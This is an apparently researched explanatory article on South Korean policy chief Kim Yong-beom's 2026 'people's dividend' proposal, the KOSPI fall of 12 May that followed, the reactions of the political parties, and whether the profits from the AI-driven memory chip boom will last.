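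Several of these uses came from his views on work. Because AI was quickly replacing routine tasks, he doubted that policies aimed only at preserving jobs could keep the economy lively for long. He wanted to guarantee everyone one chance in a lifetime to start a business, with a safety net for those who failed. In support of funding artists, he argued that AI would take over production and leave people with "relationships, senses, expression, and meaning", so spending on culture would also distribute income. In the same post, he called for immigration to bring in both engineers and care workers for an ageing society, but he did not list this as a use of the dividend.

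Most of the suggestions would not reach "all citizens". A young founder, a farmer and a pensioner would each get something, but a 45-year-old office worker in Seoul might get only the retraining account. Debt reduction or a national savings fund would come closer, since everyone has some stake in the public finances, though few people would call either a dividend.

Kim cited Norway as a model for planning ahead. It began putting its oil revenue into a sovereign wealth fund in the 1990s and spends the returns under fixed fiscal rules. He contrasted this with South Korea's chip boom of 2021 and 2022, when, he wrote, the government spent its excess tax revenue without settling on any principles beforehand. He warned that the new boom could be far larger, and that spending the money the same way again would waste a historic opportunity.

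Norway is a good precedent for deciding the rules early, but a weaker one for the claim that citizens are owed a share. Its oil belonged to the state before anyone pumped it, while Samsung and SK hynix belong to their shareholders. Kim acknowledged that South Korea's situation was different but said the question was the same. Most of the uses he listed also involve spending on people now, whereas Norway became an example to other countries by saving.

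### Whether the conclusion follows

Evidence could settle some of Kim's steps, at least in principle. Others depend on what people think is fair.

| Step | Kind of claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| AI is industrial infrastructure | Factual | How much AI spending goes on chips, power and buildings |
| Each new use adds memory demand | Forecast | Whether demand grows faster than engineers find ways to use less memory |
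| Few can supply it | Factual | How quickly rivals can build capacity |
| Excess profits may last | Forecast, plus a judgement about what profit is normal | Future memory prices and the chosen baseline |
| The profits concentrate within South Korea | Factual | Share ownership, pay and taxes |
| The whole nation built the base | Historical, with a moral implication | What the public contributed, and whether contributing creates a claim |
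| Part should return to all citizens | Moral | Whether the earlier steps are enough to support it |

Kim's argument needs a further premise that people who help build an industrial base are owed a share of its later earnings, on top of the wages and public services they have already received from it. Without this premise, someone could agree that the nation's efforts made Samsung possible and still reply that Samsung repays the nation through its ordinary taxes.

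That reply works well against a new levy on profits, but much less well against a plan to spend excess tax revenue, because the companies would pay only their ordinary taxes. The case for such a plan also hardly depends on the half-century of national effort. Tax revenue belongs to the public wherever it comes from, and a surprise surplus from a banking boom would raise the same question of whether to spend it, save it or pay down debt. Kim said he was proposing to spend excess revenue, not to impose a new levy. His proposal therefore barely needs the premise about national effort, his most contested moral claim, which would be essential to the case for a levy.

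The premise also fits poorly with Kim's list of uses. If people earn a claim by contributing to the industrial base, retired factory workers should come well ahead of 20-year-old founders. The premise does apply naturally to farmers. On 28 April, two weeks before Kim's post, ruling-party lawmaker Moon Geum-joo argued that farmers and fishermen had helped make the chip boom possible by putting up with free trade agreements that opened their markets to imports. Moon wanted a share of the benefits to go to the rural communities harmed by the agreements. That argument supports compensating particular people rather than paying everyone.

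Kim's second argument does not depend on a debt to the past. He wrote that using part of the excess profits to support social stability and ease the costs of transition "is not simple redistribution but part of the cost of maintaining the system". In other words, a society in which AI enriches a few and unsettles the rest may stop working, and preventing that is worth paying for. The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke emphasised this side of the post in *AI Backlash Will Cost More Than a Dividend* (2026), calling the post "techno-optimist" but concerned with softening AI's effect on employment.

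The stability argument fits Kim's list better, since it explains why money should go to people who are retraining or starting again. But it is hard to reconcile with his condition about excess tax revenue. If the payments keep society stable, the country needs them most in a slump, when there is no excess revenue to fund them.

Neither argument requires the boom to last, because citizens who had earned a share of the profits would have earned it even if the profits were short-lived. Kim needed lasting profits because he wanted them returned "structurally", meaning through arrangements built into the country's institutions. One good year could pay for a one-time bonus, but it could not sustain a basic income or higher pensions.

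### How Kim developed the argument in June and July

After the May controversy, Kim said more about how the boom could hurt people. The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yongbeom Raises 'Real Estate Taxation + Alpha'* (2026) reported that on 20 June he wrote that the prosperity was real but narrow. Large companies' profits were soaring while local shopkeepers worried about vacant storefronts. "The average may improve, but the middle could start to shake," he wrote.

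He expected two kinds of harm. First, bonuses and export earnings would start to reach bank accounts around the end of the year, and some of the money would probably go into housing in the most desirable areas. Second, strong nominal growth would make it difficult to keep interest rates where they were. Higher rates would first hurt the self-employed and people with variable-rate loans, who had gained least from the chip boom. This made his case stronger than in May, when he had argued that many people would gain only a little, because he was now describing how the boom could leave some of them worse off.

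On 24 June Kim spoke at a forum of the Kwanhun Club, an association of journalists. He called for a public discussion of how to use excess tax revenue and said the country had to balance investing for the future, saving and supporting welfare, according to iNews24's *김용범 "국가 부유해지는데 일부 국민, 성장서 멀어져"* (2026). He also promised bold programmes for young people, funded by the extra revenue, and suggested that large company bonuses needed institutional standards, as Newspim's *김용범 "초과세수로 담대한 청년 프로그램 만들 것"* (2026) reported. The government could fund the youth programmes through an ordinary budget, without creating anything called a dividend.

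Two days later, on a YouTube talk show, he compared Seoul to London, where he said people outside finance could no longer afford to live. He asked whether society could hold together if graduates of top universities could not afford even a 33-square-metre apartment. In the same interview he argued for basic income and cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to Semafor, Hassabis, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have all suggested some form of universal basic income funded by taxes on AI companies. On 28 June Kim argued that the wealth from chips should go into new cities and industries rather than apartments, Seoul Shinmun reported in *김용범 "반도체 호황이 만든 부, 아파트 아닌 새 도시·산업에 써야"* (2026).

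In July, Kim shifted his focus from what citizens were owed to what the state should build. His post of 5 July described AI as a "production revolution" in which countries compete to organise power grids, industrial sites and supply chains. He presented welfare as an investment that links excess profits to "the next generation's production capacity and social trust", in the translation by Sung (2026), in *Chief Presidential Secretary for Policy Kim Yong-beom*. He wrote that fair distribution makes greater production possible. On 18 July he added that AI could require a larger physical base than heavy industry does, and called for more fiscal support, according to 김 (2026), in *김용범 "AI, 거대한 물적기반 요구…국가 과제는 생산능력 관계 조직"*.

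In May, Kim argued that citizens had a claim because of what the nation had already done. By July he was justifying spending on them by what they might produce later, which was a considerable change. The new argument is easier to make to a finance ministry and avoids the dispute over who built Samsung. But it gives citizens less protection, because a government spending to increase future production will often choose a power line over a payment to a pensioner.

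Kim also tried to limit the state's role. On 21 July he wrote that the AI market was "locked" rather than empty, because companies were waiting for assured demand and none would move first. He said the state should open the market and then step back, whereas in his view China's state goes on to take ownership and control (NewsTomato's *김용범 "AI 시대, 국가 역할은 시장 여는 것"* (2026)). According to Financial News' report on the post, his goal was an "AI basic society" that would put a fishing rod in everyone's hands, and he described access to AI as a basic right. The fishing rod stands for a means of earning a living, which is different from a dividend.

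Kim Min-seok returned to Kim Yong-beom's older argument when critics attacked the K-Bonus at the start of December. He defended the bonus by pointing to the state's role in the chip industry and the people's contribution, the news site Insight reported on 3 December.

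## The stock market fall and political dispute of 12 May 2026

Kim Yong-beom published his people's dividend post shortly before midnight on Monday 11 May, about nine hours before the South Korean stock market opened. On Tuesday morning the KOSPI climbed to within a third of a point of 8,000, a level it had never reached. Around 10 a.m. it fell steeply, then recovered some of the loss.

| 12 May 2026 | KOSPI | Change from Monday's close (7,822.24) |
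|---|---|---|
| Open, 9 a.m. | 7,953.41 | +1.7% |
| High, early in the session | 7,999.67 | +2.3% |
| Low, some time after 10 a.m. | 7,421.71 | −5.1% |
| 1:30 p.m. | 7,632.12 | −2.4% |
| Close, 3:30 p.m. | 7,643.15 | −2.3% |

Both chipmakers' shares set records early that morning, Samsung at 291,500 won and SK hynix at 1,967,000 won. They finished the day 2.28 and 2.39 percent down, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KOSPI Closes Down Over 2% at 7,640* (2026). Foreign investors sold 5.6 trillion won more in shares than they bought, and South Korean individuals bought most of what they sold. (Other newspapers put foreign net selling at anything from 5.1 trillion to 6.6 trillion won.)

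### The case that the post caused the fall

Bloomberg attributed the fall to investors' fears of a new tax. Bloomberg Tax's *Korea Roils Market by Floating 'Citizen Dividend' From AI* (2026) reported that investors struggled to work out the scope of Kim's proposal, and that the index recovered some of its losses after he clarified that he meant excess tax revenue.

The distinction matters to shareholders because a share's value depends on the profit left after tax. If a company pays 25 percent tax, it keeps 75 won of every 100 won it earns. A new tax of 10 won would leave it with 65, or 13 percent less. If investors saw a one-in-three chance of such a tax, and expected it to be permanent, they would pay about 4 percent less for the shares. Government spending of the 25 won the company already owes would not reduce the profit left for shareholders. So a modest suspicion of a new tax could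 cause a fall as large as the one on 12 May.

Some people did understand the post that way. The news agency AFP reported that Kim had proposed "a tax on AI profits", in a story The Star published as *South Korea floats AI profit social tax as tech giants boom* (2026). The Financial Times found investors who blamed him directly, according to Oninvest's *Seoul has proposed sharing AI earnings with citizens*. The fund manager Chaewon Lee told the newspaper that Kim had at first proposed redistributing both corporate profits and the extra tax revenue. The chairman of the Korea Corporate Governance Forum, which campaigns for shareholders' rights, said investors worried that the government might retreat from its market reforms. These comments are good evidence that the post alarmed some investors, but they can't show how much of the selling came from alarmed investors.

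### Conflicting accounts of the timing

The first hour of trading is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's account. The Asia Business Daily pointed out that the post had been public since the previous night, yet the market opened higher and shares in Samsung and SK hynix, the two companies with most to lose from a chip tax, hit record prices.

The post was long, in Korean and published near midnight, so many foreign investors may have learned of it only from the next morning's headlines. *Facebook Post Crashed South Korean Kospi by 5%*, an article on the Ukrainian news site razomua.media, said the index fell around 10 a.m. as news of the post began to spread. If that is right, the delay between the post and the fall is only weak evidence that the post didn't cause it.

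Other reports made the link look closer than it was by getting the time of the post wrong. The Asia Business Daily's *KOSPI Plunges... Foreign Media Cite Yongbum Kim's AI National Dividend Proposal* said the 10 a.m. plunge came "immediately after" Kim posted. *KOSPI Ends Lower After Briefly Hitting 7,999* (Seo, 2026) also dated the post to 12 May. Both articles implied that Kim had posted during trading and that the market had reacted at once.

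The timing of the recovery is also in dispute. The Asia Business Daily disputed Bloomberg's account on the grounds that the index widened its losses in the afternoon. But *KOSPI Falls to as Low as 7,421, Trades Around 7,630* (Lim, 2026) shows that by 1:30 p.m. the index had already regained 210 of the 221 points it would recover by the close. Kim's clarification could therefore have caused most of the rebound only if he made it before 1:30, and the South Korean reports that repeat Bloomberg's account don't say when he made it. In Financial News' *KOSPI Composite Index closes at 7,643.15* (2026), Kang Jin-hyuk, an analyst at Shinhan Investment & Securities, didn't mention Kim and said bargain hunters had stepped in because the drop looked overdone.

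Homin Lee, a strategist at the Swiss bank Lombard Odier, argued that the speed of the decline showed Kim's comment was the trigger, according to razomua.media. A fast fall shows that many investors wanted to sell at once, but it doesn't show why.

### Other pressures on the market

The KOSPI was already overheated. It had risen 18.5 percent between the start of May and the close on 11 May, while Samsung had gained 29 percent and SK hynix 46 percent, according to Korea Economic Daily's *Kospi Falls 2.3% to 7,643 After Nearly Touching 8,000*. Han Ji-young, an analyst at Kiwoom Securities, told the newspaper that the concentration of gains in chip shares was the main reason for the fall. He said the immediate triggers included the war between the United States and Iran and an upcoming US inflation report.

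Such a rally makes some funds sell automatically. A fund that limits Samsung to 20 percent of its holdings, for example, must sell shares when a price rise takes Samsung above the limit. Seo reported that this rebalancing probably added to the selling. Yang Ji-hwan, head of research at Daishin Securities, also pointed to stalled talks between the United States and Iran and to surging long-term bond yields in the United States and Japan.

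Foreign investors had been selling heavily since 7 May, four days before the post. Financial News (2026) reported on 8 May that they had sold a net 6.7 trillion won of shares the day before, more than any of the totals for 12 May. (The English version mistakenly gives a tenth of that figure.) Their selling streak lasted 19 trading days, the longest since 2020, according to Herald Business' *Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix see 5 trillion won in net selling*.

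But foreign selling alone can't explain the fall either. The index rose on 7, 8 and 11 May while foreigners sold. On 13 May they sold another 3.8 trillion won, but the KOSPI gained 2.6 percent and closed at a record 7,844.01, as The Asia Business Daily's *Started Lower, Then Rebounded* (2026) reported. Other investors were willing to buy the shares at steady or rising prices on those days, but not around 10 a.m. on 12 May. Neither the long rally nor the war explains why they held back at that hour.

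The losses across industries count against the idea that investors mainly feared a tax on chipmakers. Electronics shares fell 2.3 percent, the same as the whole index, while securities firms fell 6.3 percent and construction companies 5 percent. These figures fit better with ordinary profit-taking, or with a broader fear that the government was turning against business, which would hurt brokers because they depend on a rising market.

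A labour dispute may also have contributed to Samsung's fall. At 1:30 p.m. its shares were down 3.7 percent and SK hynix's only 0.7 percent, although SK hynix depends more on memory and a chip tax should have hurt it at least as much. Samsung was in talks that day with a union threatening an 18-day strike from 21 May, according to Tom's Hardware's *South Korean official proposes 'citizen dividend' payouts from AI windfall*. The gap between the two companies' losses had closed by the end of trading.

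Three days later, the KOSPI passed 8,000 for the first time and then fell 6.1 percent by the close, as Financial News' *KOSPI Composite Index Plunges More Than 6% After Hitting 8,000* (2026) reported. President Lee had by then publicly explained that Kim meant tax revenue, so a new misunderstanding about a chip tax is an unlikely cause, and the market could evidently fall sharply from that level without one.

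The post probably added to the selling on 12 May and may have set off the turn at 10 a.m., but the evidence doesn't support the claim that it caused the whole fall.

### Evidence that could settle the cause

An event study using minute-by-minute data could settle much of this. It would compare how share prices moved around the time of the news with how they would normally have moved given what other markets were doing. Researchers would need the minute the first English-language headlines about the post appeared, as well as prices for Samsung, SK hynix and similar companies abroad, such as Kioxia in Tokyo.

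The post would be the likely trigger if the two South Korean chipmakers dropped within minutes of the headlines while Kioxia held steady. If the selling began before the headlines, or Kioxia fell just as sharply, something else probably caused the fall. The recovery could be tested the same way against the time of Kim's clarification. Exchange records of who was selling around 10 a.m. would help distinguish foreign investors reacting to news from funds rebalancing on schedule.

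### The clarification and the presidential office's disavowal

Kim clarified that he was not proposing a windfall tax, which was already fairly clear from his full post. The clarification was new mainly to investors who had seen only the passages on excess profits.

The presidential office said in a separate notice on 12 May that the post was Kim's personal opinion, "unrelated to any internal discussion or review". The notice probably came too late to affect that day's trading. It came after the market closed, according to razomua.media, and Financial News did not mention it in a 3:20 p.m. report on the post, ten minutes before trading ended.

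Kim told investors that the idea would not cost companies anything, while Lee's office told them that it was not government policy. Neither statement ruled out adopting it later, and the next day Lee defended the substance of the idea. In one Asia Business Daily translation, Lee describes a plan that the government "is reviewing", which would contradict his office's notice. The newspaper later translated the same remark as a proposal to *consider* such payments, which would be consistent with the notice.

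On 14 May the office sent Bloomberg a protest letter demanding a correction and an apology, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Blue House Protests Bloomberg's "Distorted Reporting on AI National Dividend"*. The office rejected any suggestion that Kim had clarified his position belatedly, and said that Bloomberg's "inaccurate framing" had confused the market and hurt investor sentiment. It thus accepted that news of the proposal had affected investors, but blamed the reporting rather than the post.

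Bloomberg later issued a correction, which Lee praised on 21 May as an example to South Korean newspapers. According to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Praises Bloomberg's Correction on 'National Dividend'*, the correction made clear that Kim's proposal concerned excess tax revenue. It did not settle whether Kim's post had moved the market.

### The parties' reactions before the local elections

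The dispute broke out three weeks before the local elections of 3 June. Jang Dong-hyuk, leader of the opposition People Power Party, attacked the idea of a people's dividend at the launch of a regional election committee. He asked whether taking money that companies had earned and redistributing it was something "only the Communist Party does".

Other members of his party called for Kim's removal. Its floor leader, Song Eon-seok, demanded that Lee dismiss Kim, as The Asia Business Daily's *Blue House Policy Chief's 'National Dividend' Proposal* reported. Song said the chip industry had grown through the capital and risk-taking of companies and their investors, and that treating its success as the state's was "anti-market". The lawmaker Park Su-young asked where companies would find money for future investment if their operating profit went to unions and the public.

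Park's question doesn't apply to a plan to spend tax that the companies already owe. Choi Eun-seok, another of the party's lawmakers, raised a stronger objection, arguing that if the government tells companies that "excess profits belong to the people", they will expect it to take more whenever they succeed. That expectation could discourage investment even without a new tax. It could also prove correct, since a government that had promised citizens regular payments would be under pressure to find new revenue once the excess ran out.

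The People Power Party rejected the clarification. On 14 May Jang said that Kim's idea reflected Lee's real intentions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Jang Donghyuk*. After the letter to Bloomberg, a party commentary called the distinction between excess profits and excess tax revenue a "petty word game", Financial News (2026) reported. The distinction matters because it decides whether companies pay more.

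The ruling Democratic Party was slower to respond. On 12 May its floor spokesperson said only that the party might review the idea. Ahn Do-geol, one of its lawmakers, defended the idea more fully on Facebook. He wrote that Kim wanted to agree on principles for using a large corporate tax surplus before it arrived, so that the government would not spend it arbitrarily. He added that nobody was forcing companies to share their profits.

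By 14 May this was the party's official position. Its chief spokesperson, Kang Jun-hyun, said it was "utterly absurd" to call the proposal socialism or to blame it for the market's fall, according to Financial News' *Ruling Party Says, "It Makes No Sense"* (2026). He was right that the post wasn't a plan to seize profits, but he overstated his case about the market, since professional investors had told the Financial Times that Kim's remarks worried them.

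The party defended Kim without adopting his idea. Jung Cheong-rae, its leader at the time, said there had been no discussion with the administration and that academics should study the matter before anyone drafted a law. Han Jeoung-ae, who chaired its policy committee, was more supportive, arguing that AI was reducing jobs while factories produced more goods, so there had to be some way to ensure people could buy them. One ruling-party official told The Asia Business Daily that in sensitive situations people could mistake a single word from a presidential aide for a policy signal. Others in the party wanted more careful messages with the elections so close.

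## Whether the chip profits will last

Kim Yong-beom wanted a permanent way of sharing the chip profits, so he needed them to last. High profits in the memory business have usually been short-lived. Samsung and SK hynix earned record profits in 2018, but in 2023 Samsung's chip division and SK hynix together lost more than 22 trillion won.

### The memory cycle

When memory is scarce, prices rise, so manufacturers tend to order new plants at about the same time, without knowing how much their rivals will produce. The plants take years to build and equip. Meanwhile, the shortage continues, prices climb further and more projects look worthwhile. When the plants open, the industry can have far more chips than customers want at the going price.

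Customers make the swings larger. A PC maker that fears running short orders more memory than it needs and stores the rest. Once prices start to fall, it stops ordering and uses up its stock, so memory sales drop much further than PC sales.

Manufacturers are also slow to cut output. Suppose a chip costs 6,000 won to make, and 4,000 won of that is its share of the cost of buildings and machines the company has already paid for. If the price drops to 5,000 won, the company loses 1,000 won on each chip. But stopping production would be worse, because the company would give up 5,000 won of revenue to save 2,000 won of materials and power. So the factories keep running, and prices can stay below full cost for a long time. Eventually the losses make companies cancel new plants, which leads to the next shortage.

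Cloud data centres and smartphones drove the boom of 2018. The slump of 2023 followed a pandemic rush for PCs and other electronics that left customers with large stocks of chips. The companies' annual results, in trillions of won, show how far profits swung.

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung chip division, operating profit | 44.6 | 14.0 | −14.9 |
| SK hynix, operating profit | 20.8 | 2.7 | −7.7 |
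| SK hynix, revenue | 40.4 | 27.0 | 32.8 |

SK hynix's revenue in 2023 was only 19 percent lower than in 2018. It made a loss because its yearly costs had doubled to about 40 trillion won, partly from years of expansion and partly from buying Intel's NAND flash business.

Worldwide memory sales fell 29 percent in 2023, to $92 billion, but reached $230 billion in 2025 and are forecast to reach $804 billion in 2026, according to industry figures in the July 2026 issue of *Nara Economy*, a Korea Development Institute magazine. No earlier boom came close to that, so past cycles are an uncertain guide to this one.

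### Why this boom could last longer

Lee Seung-woo, head of research at Eugene Investment & Securities, argued in the magazine that the shortage may be more than an ordinary cycle. Running an AI model takes memory for its weights and for intermediate results from all the text in the conversation or document so far. These stored results, called the KV cache, grow as conversations get longer and as several AI agents work on the same task. A company can postpone training a model, but demand from running models grows with the number of users and the amount of work they give the models.

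This supports Kim's claim that each new use of AI adds to the demand for memory. It doesn't show that profits will stay high, because profits depend on demand outpacing supply. Demand also grew throughout the smartphone era, but the industry still had slumps. Lee Seung-woo himself wrote that the memory business would remain cyclical.

Long-term contracts are a better reason to expect steadier profits. By August, Samsung had signed agreements with its five largest data-centre customers and was in final talks with five more, according to 金融界's *高盛：市场对存储器行业担忧过度，重申三星电子及SK海力士“买入”评级* (2026), a report on research by the investment bank Goldman Sachs. The bank expected these multi-year contracts to cover 60 to 70 percent of Samsung's planned capacity. It also estimated that Samsung and SK hynix held less than four weeks' stock of memory, below the normal four to five, so they had no excess stock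 to clear.

How much protection a contract gives depends on its terms. Micron has signed 26 agreements that include $32 billion in prepayments and other financial commitments, according to *强劲的2027、审慎的2028* (张, 2026). Customers must pay for the agreed amount even if they don't take it. But only some of the agreements fix a price or a price range, and others have no pricing terms. A contract without a price keeps the factory busy in a slump but does little to protect its profit margin.

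Customers might also break a contract if the market price fell far enough. Goldman estimated that doing so would start to save them money once ordinary DRAM was roughly 32 to 54 percent cheaper than the bank had forecast. So the contracts should hold in a mild downturn and are least reliable in a severe one. Even then, Goldman thought defaults would add relatively little to the damage.

HBM will keep taking factory capacity from ordinary memory. The newest generation of HBM is harder to make, so more of the chips fail. Goldman expects the HBM market to grow from $60 billion in 2026 to $200 billion in 2027, mostly through higher prices. Samsung has already sold all the HBM it can make in 2027. Goldman thinks 2027 may be the tightest year for DRAM supply in 15 years.

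The Bank of Korea was also confident, telling a lawmaker in writing in July that chips were in short supply worldwide, that supply was expanding slowly and that the boom would continue for some time (Central Banking, *BoK sees AI boom continuing*). In August its research director said he expected the shortage to last at least until the middle of 2027, and that what happened next would depend on AI demand and how quickly manufacturers added capacity (임 and 이, 2026, *성장률 3.3%로 끌어올린 반도체…한은 "내년 상반기까지 호황"*).

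### New factories in the United States and China

Manufacturers have responded to high prices by building more plants, much as they did in earlier booms. Micron spent more than $25 billion on plants and equipment in its 2026 financial year and plans to spend considerably more in 2027. Samsung and SK hynix are also bringing forward new plants, including Samsung's HBM factory at Onyang, which is due to start production in June 2028.

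Samsung and SK hynix face a newer competitor in CXMT, China's main DRAM maker. Goldman assumes that CXMT's output, measured in total storage capacity, will grow by 48 percent in 2026, 36 percent in 2027 and 32 percent in 2028. At those rates, CXMT would make about 2.7 times as much memory in 2028 as it did in 2025. Goldman also expects CXMT to start supplying older generations of HBM in 2027 and to have 6 percent of the HBM market in 2028.

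A Bank of Korea study of 26 November identified the Chinese expansion as one difference between this boom and earlier ones. In the past, the leading companies raised output when a newcomer threatened to enter the market, which held prices down. This time prices rose even as supply grew, and Chinese manufacturers entered, according to 홍 (2026), in *한은 "반도체 복합 충격 와도 내년 3%대 성장·수출 1조달러"*. The high prices that produced the record profits of 2026 are therefore also funding a competitor that could reduce the Korean companies' profits.

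### Dependence on a few data-centre builders

Five American companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) account for 75 percent of the world's AI investment in 2026, according to Bank of Korea figures in IntelliNews' *Bank of Korea flags semiconductor inflation risks* (2026). If two or three of them cut back at the same time, the memory makers would have few other customers large enough to replace them.

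Memory prices can fall even while spending on memory rises. Bloomberg Intelligence forecasts that growth in investment by the largest American and Chinese technology companies will slow from 95 percent in 2026 to 13 percent in 2028. If these companies raised their memory budgets by 13 percent in a year when manufacturers made 25 percent more memory, and they bought all of it, the average price would fall by about 10 percent.

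Memory's share of these budgets also looks hard to sustain. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecast that the largest cloud companies would raise their capital spending by 50 percent in 2027, and that memory's share of it would rise from 47 percent to 68 percent. For every $100 they spent in 2026, they would spend $150 in 2027, with memory rising from $47 to $102 and everything else, including processors and buildings, falling from $53 to $48. It is hard to see why a company would more than double its spending on memory while spending less on the machines that use it. Companies facing that increase have strong reasons to find ways to use less memory, and Goldman lists such savings among the main risks to its forecast.

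Companies are borrowing some of the money for data centres, and the way they do it worries the Bank of Korea. Technology companies have issued more bonds since late 2025, and insuring against default by some of them has become more expensive. Data-centre investors may also keep debt off their balance sheets by holding it in separate companies. Suppliers such as Nvidia also finance customers who then buy their processors. The central bank compared this vendor financing to the dot-com bubble of the 1990s. Such financing makes demand look stronger than it is, because some buyers could not pay without the seller's help.

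The November study listed four things that could end the boom: AI services taking too long to make money, tighter financing, new memory production, and customers struggling to pay for ordinary memory. It noted that some businesses were already switching to cheaper AI. These could easily happen together, since disappointing AI revenue would also make lenders more cautious.

### Prices and forecasts in late 2026

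By autumn, memory prices were still rising, but more slowly. TrendForce expected fourth-quarter contract prices to rise 10 to 15 percent for ordinary DRAM and 15 to 20 percent for NAND flash, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). In the first quarter, some DRAM prices had risen nearly 83 percent.

Buyers still could not get all the chips they wanted, even as price growth slowed. In October, Han (2026) reported in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that shortages were getting worse and that industry sources expected supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent over the next two to three quarters. Because new capacity is on the way, that forecast probably refers to the supply left for smaller buyers rather than total output.

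On 18 November, TrendForce forecast that ordinary DRAM prices would rise 5 to 10 percent in the first quarter of 2027, 3 to 8 percent in the second, and 0 to 5 percent in each of the third and fourth, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At the middle of each range, prices would rise about 19 percent over the year.

A week later, TrendForce lowered its revenue forecasts for 2027. Some cloud companies had begun to cut their orders for server memory and storage drives, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). Other cloud companies quickly took up the spare DRAM, but demand for NAND still fell short of supply. TrendForce expects NAND contract prices to stay flat or fall by up to 5 percent in the first quarter of 2027, and to decline from the second quarter on (金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元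 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026)). NAND could go from double-digit price increases to a downturn within about six months. It brings in more than a quarter of memory revenue at both Samsung and SK hynix.

TrendForce still forecasts that worldwide DRAM revenue will grow 69 percent in 2027, although prices level off that year. Prices rose throughout 2026, so even a flat price in 2027 would be well above the 2026 average.

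DRAM prices are expected to fall later than flash prices, with TrendForce's central forecast putting the first broad decline in the first quarter of 2028, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026). DRAM buying has already slowed slightly because of uncertainty about US policy on data centres and about whether Nvidia will keep financing "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI processors (第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026)). Micron's managers instead expect supply in both 2027 and 2028 to be tighter than in 2026. They know their order book better than outsiders do, but they also benefit if customers believe that memory will stay scarce.

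Goldman cut its share price targets for both South Korean companies in November because it expects ordinary DRAM prices to fall in 2028. *"반도체 호시절도 내년까지"…삼전닉스 목표가 잇따라 낮춘 IB들* (김, 2026) reports that Goldman forecasts a drop of about 20 percent that year as the shortage nearly disappears. But Goldman isn't forecasting a repeat of 2023, because it also expects prices to rise 32 percent in 2027, which would leave the average DRAM price in 2028 about 7 percent higher than in 2026.

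Investors were gloomier. On 23 November Samsung's shares closed at 177,500 won, 39 percent below their record, and SK hynix's closed at 1,085,000 won, 45 percent below theirs. Both records had been set on the morning after Kim's post. The companies had since reported far higher profits, so investors were evidently worried about 2028 rather than current results.

### The Bank of Korea's growth forecasts

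On 26 November the Bank of Korea raised its economic growth forecasts to 3.9 percent for 2026 and 4.1 percent for 2027. Its governor, Shin Hyun-song, based his confidence on chip companies' orders, sales and long-term contracts, according to *BOK sharply upgrades 2027 growth forecast to 4.1% from 2.9%* (Lee Hyo-jin, 2026).

These forecasts are for real GDP, which leaves out price changes, so they don't directly predict profits. The economy could grow by 4.1 percent while memory became cheaper and the chipmakers earned less. Part of the expected growth comes from building chip factories and data centres, and those factories will increase the supply of memory once they open.

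Chips also have a larger effect on GDP growth than they used to. The industry group that includes them rose from an average of 7.5 percent of nominal GDP in 2022–2025 to 20.7 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *한은, 내년 성장률 4.1%로 '껑충'⋯낙관 시나리오도 뛰어넘게 한 '반도체'* (이, 2026). A 10 percent rise or fall in that group's output would change national growth by about 0.75 percentage points at the old share and about 2.1 at the new one.

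The central bank raised its 2027 growth forecast from 1.8 percent in February to 2.1 percent in May, 2.9 percent in August and 4.1 percent in November, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's central bank raises 2027 growth forecast to 4.1 pct* (2026). The November figure is even higher than the 3.5 percent the bank gave in August as its optimistic scenario. The bank has underestimated the boom so far, but after errors this large, its latest forecast could also be far too high.

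The bank's November study includes a scenario in which AI investment slows, financing tightens and Chinese supply expands all at once. Memory prices would be 15 percent below the bank's main forecast in 2027 and 51 percent below it in 2028. Economic growth would be 3.4 percent in 2027 instead of 4.1, and 2.1 percent in 2028 instead of 3.0. The chipmakers would lose a much larger share of their profit than the economy would lose of its output.

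### What a fall in prices would do to profits

SK hynix had an operating margin of 72 percent in the first quarter of 2026, so for every 100 won of revenue it had 28 won of costs and 72 won of operating profit. If memory prices fell by a third while the company sold the same number of chips and its costs didn't change, that revenue would drop to about 67 won and the profit would fall by 46 percent, to about 39 won.

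| Fall in price | Revenue | Costs | Operating profit | Margin | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 28 | 72 | 72% | – |
| 20% | 80 | 28 | 52 | 65% | −28% |
| One third | 67 | 28 | 39 | 58% | −46% |
| 51% | 49 | 28 | 21 | 43% | −71% |
| 72% | 28 | 28 | 0 | 0% | −100% |

The percentage fall in profit is the percentage fall in price divided by the margin, so the same price fall cuts profit by a smaller percentage when the margin is higher. At the 42 percent margin that SK hynix had in early 2025, the same one-third fall in price would have wiped out 79 percent of its profit.

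Goldman's own test for Samsung gives a similar result. It assumed a price slump in 2028 as bad as the severe downturns of recent years. Revenue would fall by 29 percent and operating profit by 54 percent, but the margin would still be 35 percent. The method in the table gives the same numbers for a company that starts with a margin of 54 percent.

Over a longer period, assuming unchanged costs understates the fall in profit. In 2019 SK hynix's revenue fell by a third, as in the example. Given its 2018 margin of 52 percent, its profit would have dropped by about 64 percent if costs had stayed the same, but it dropped by 87 percent because costs rose by about a quarter. With the same rise in costs, the example company's profit would fall by 56 percent instead of 46. The new plants under construction will also raise costs, since the companies have to record the expense of the buildings and machines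 whether or not they can sell the chips at a good price.

Even so, prices have risen so much that a large fall would not necessarily end the boom. In the third quarter of 2026, SK hynix had revenue of 104.6 trillion won and costs of about 21 trillion. If its prices fell by a third, it would still earn about 48 trillion won a quarter, more than the 37.6 trillion it had earned when Kim wrote his post.

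### A yearly dividend or a single payment

The forecasts for 2027 are strong enough that a one-time payment doesn't depend on Kim being right about lasting profits. Once the government has collected the tax, a slump in 2028 can't undo that payment, though the government may then wish it had saved the money.

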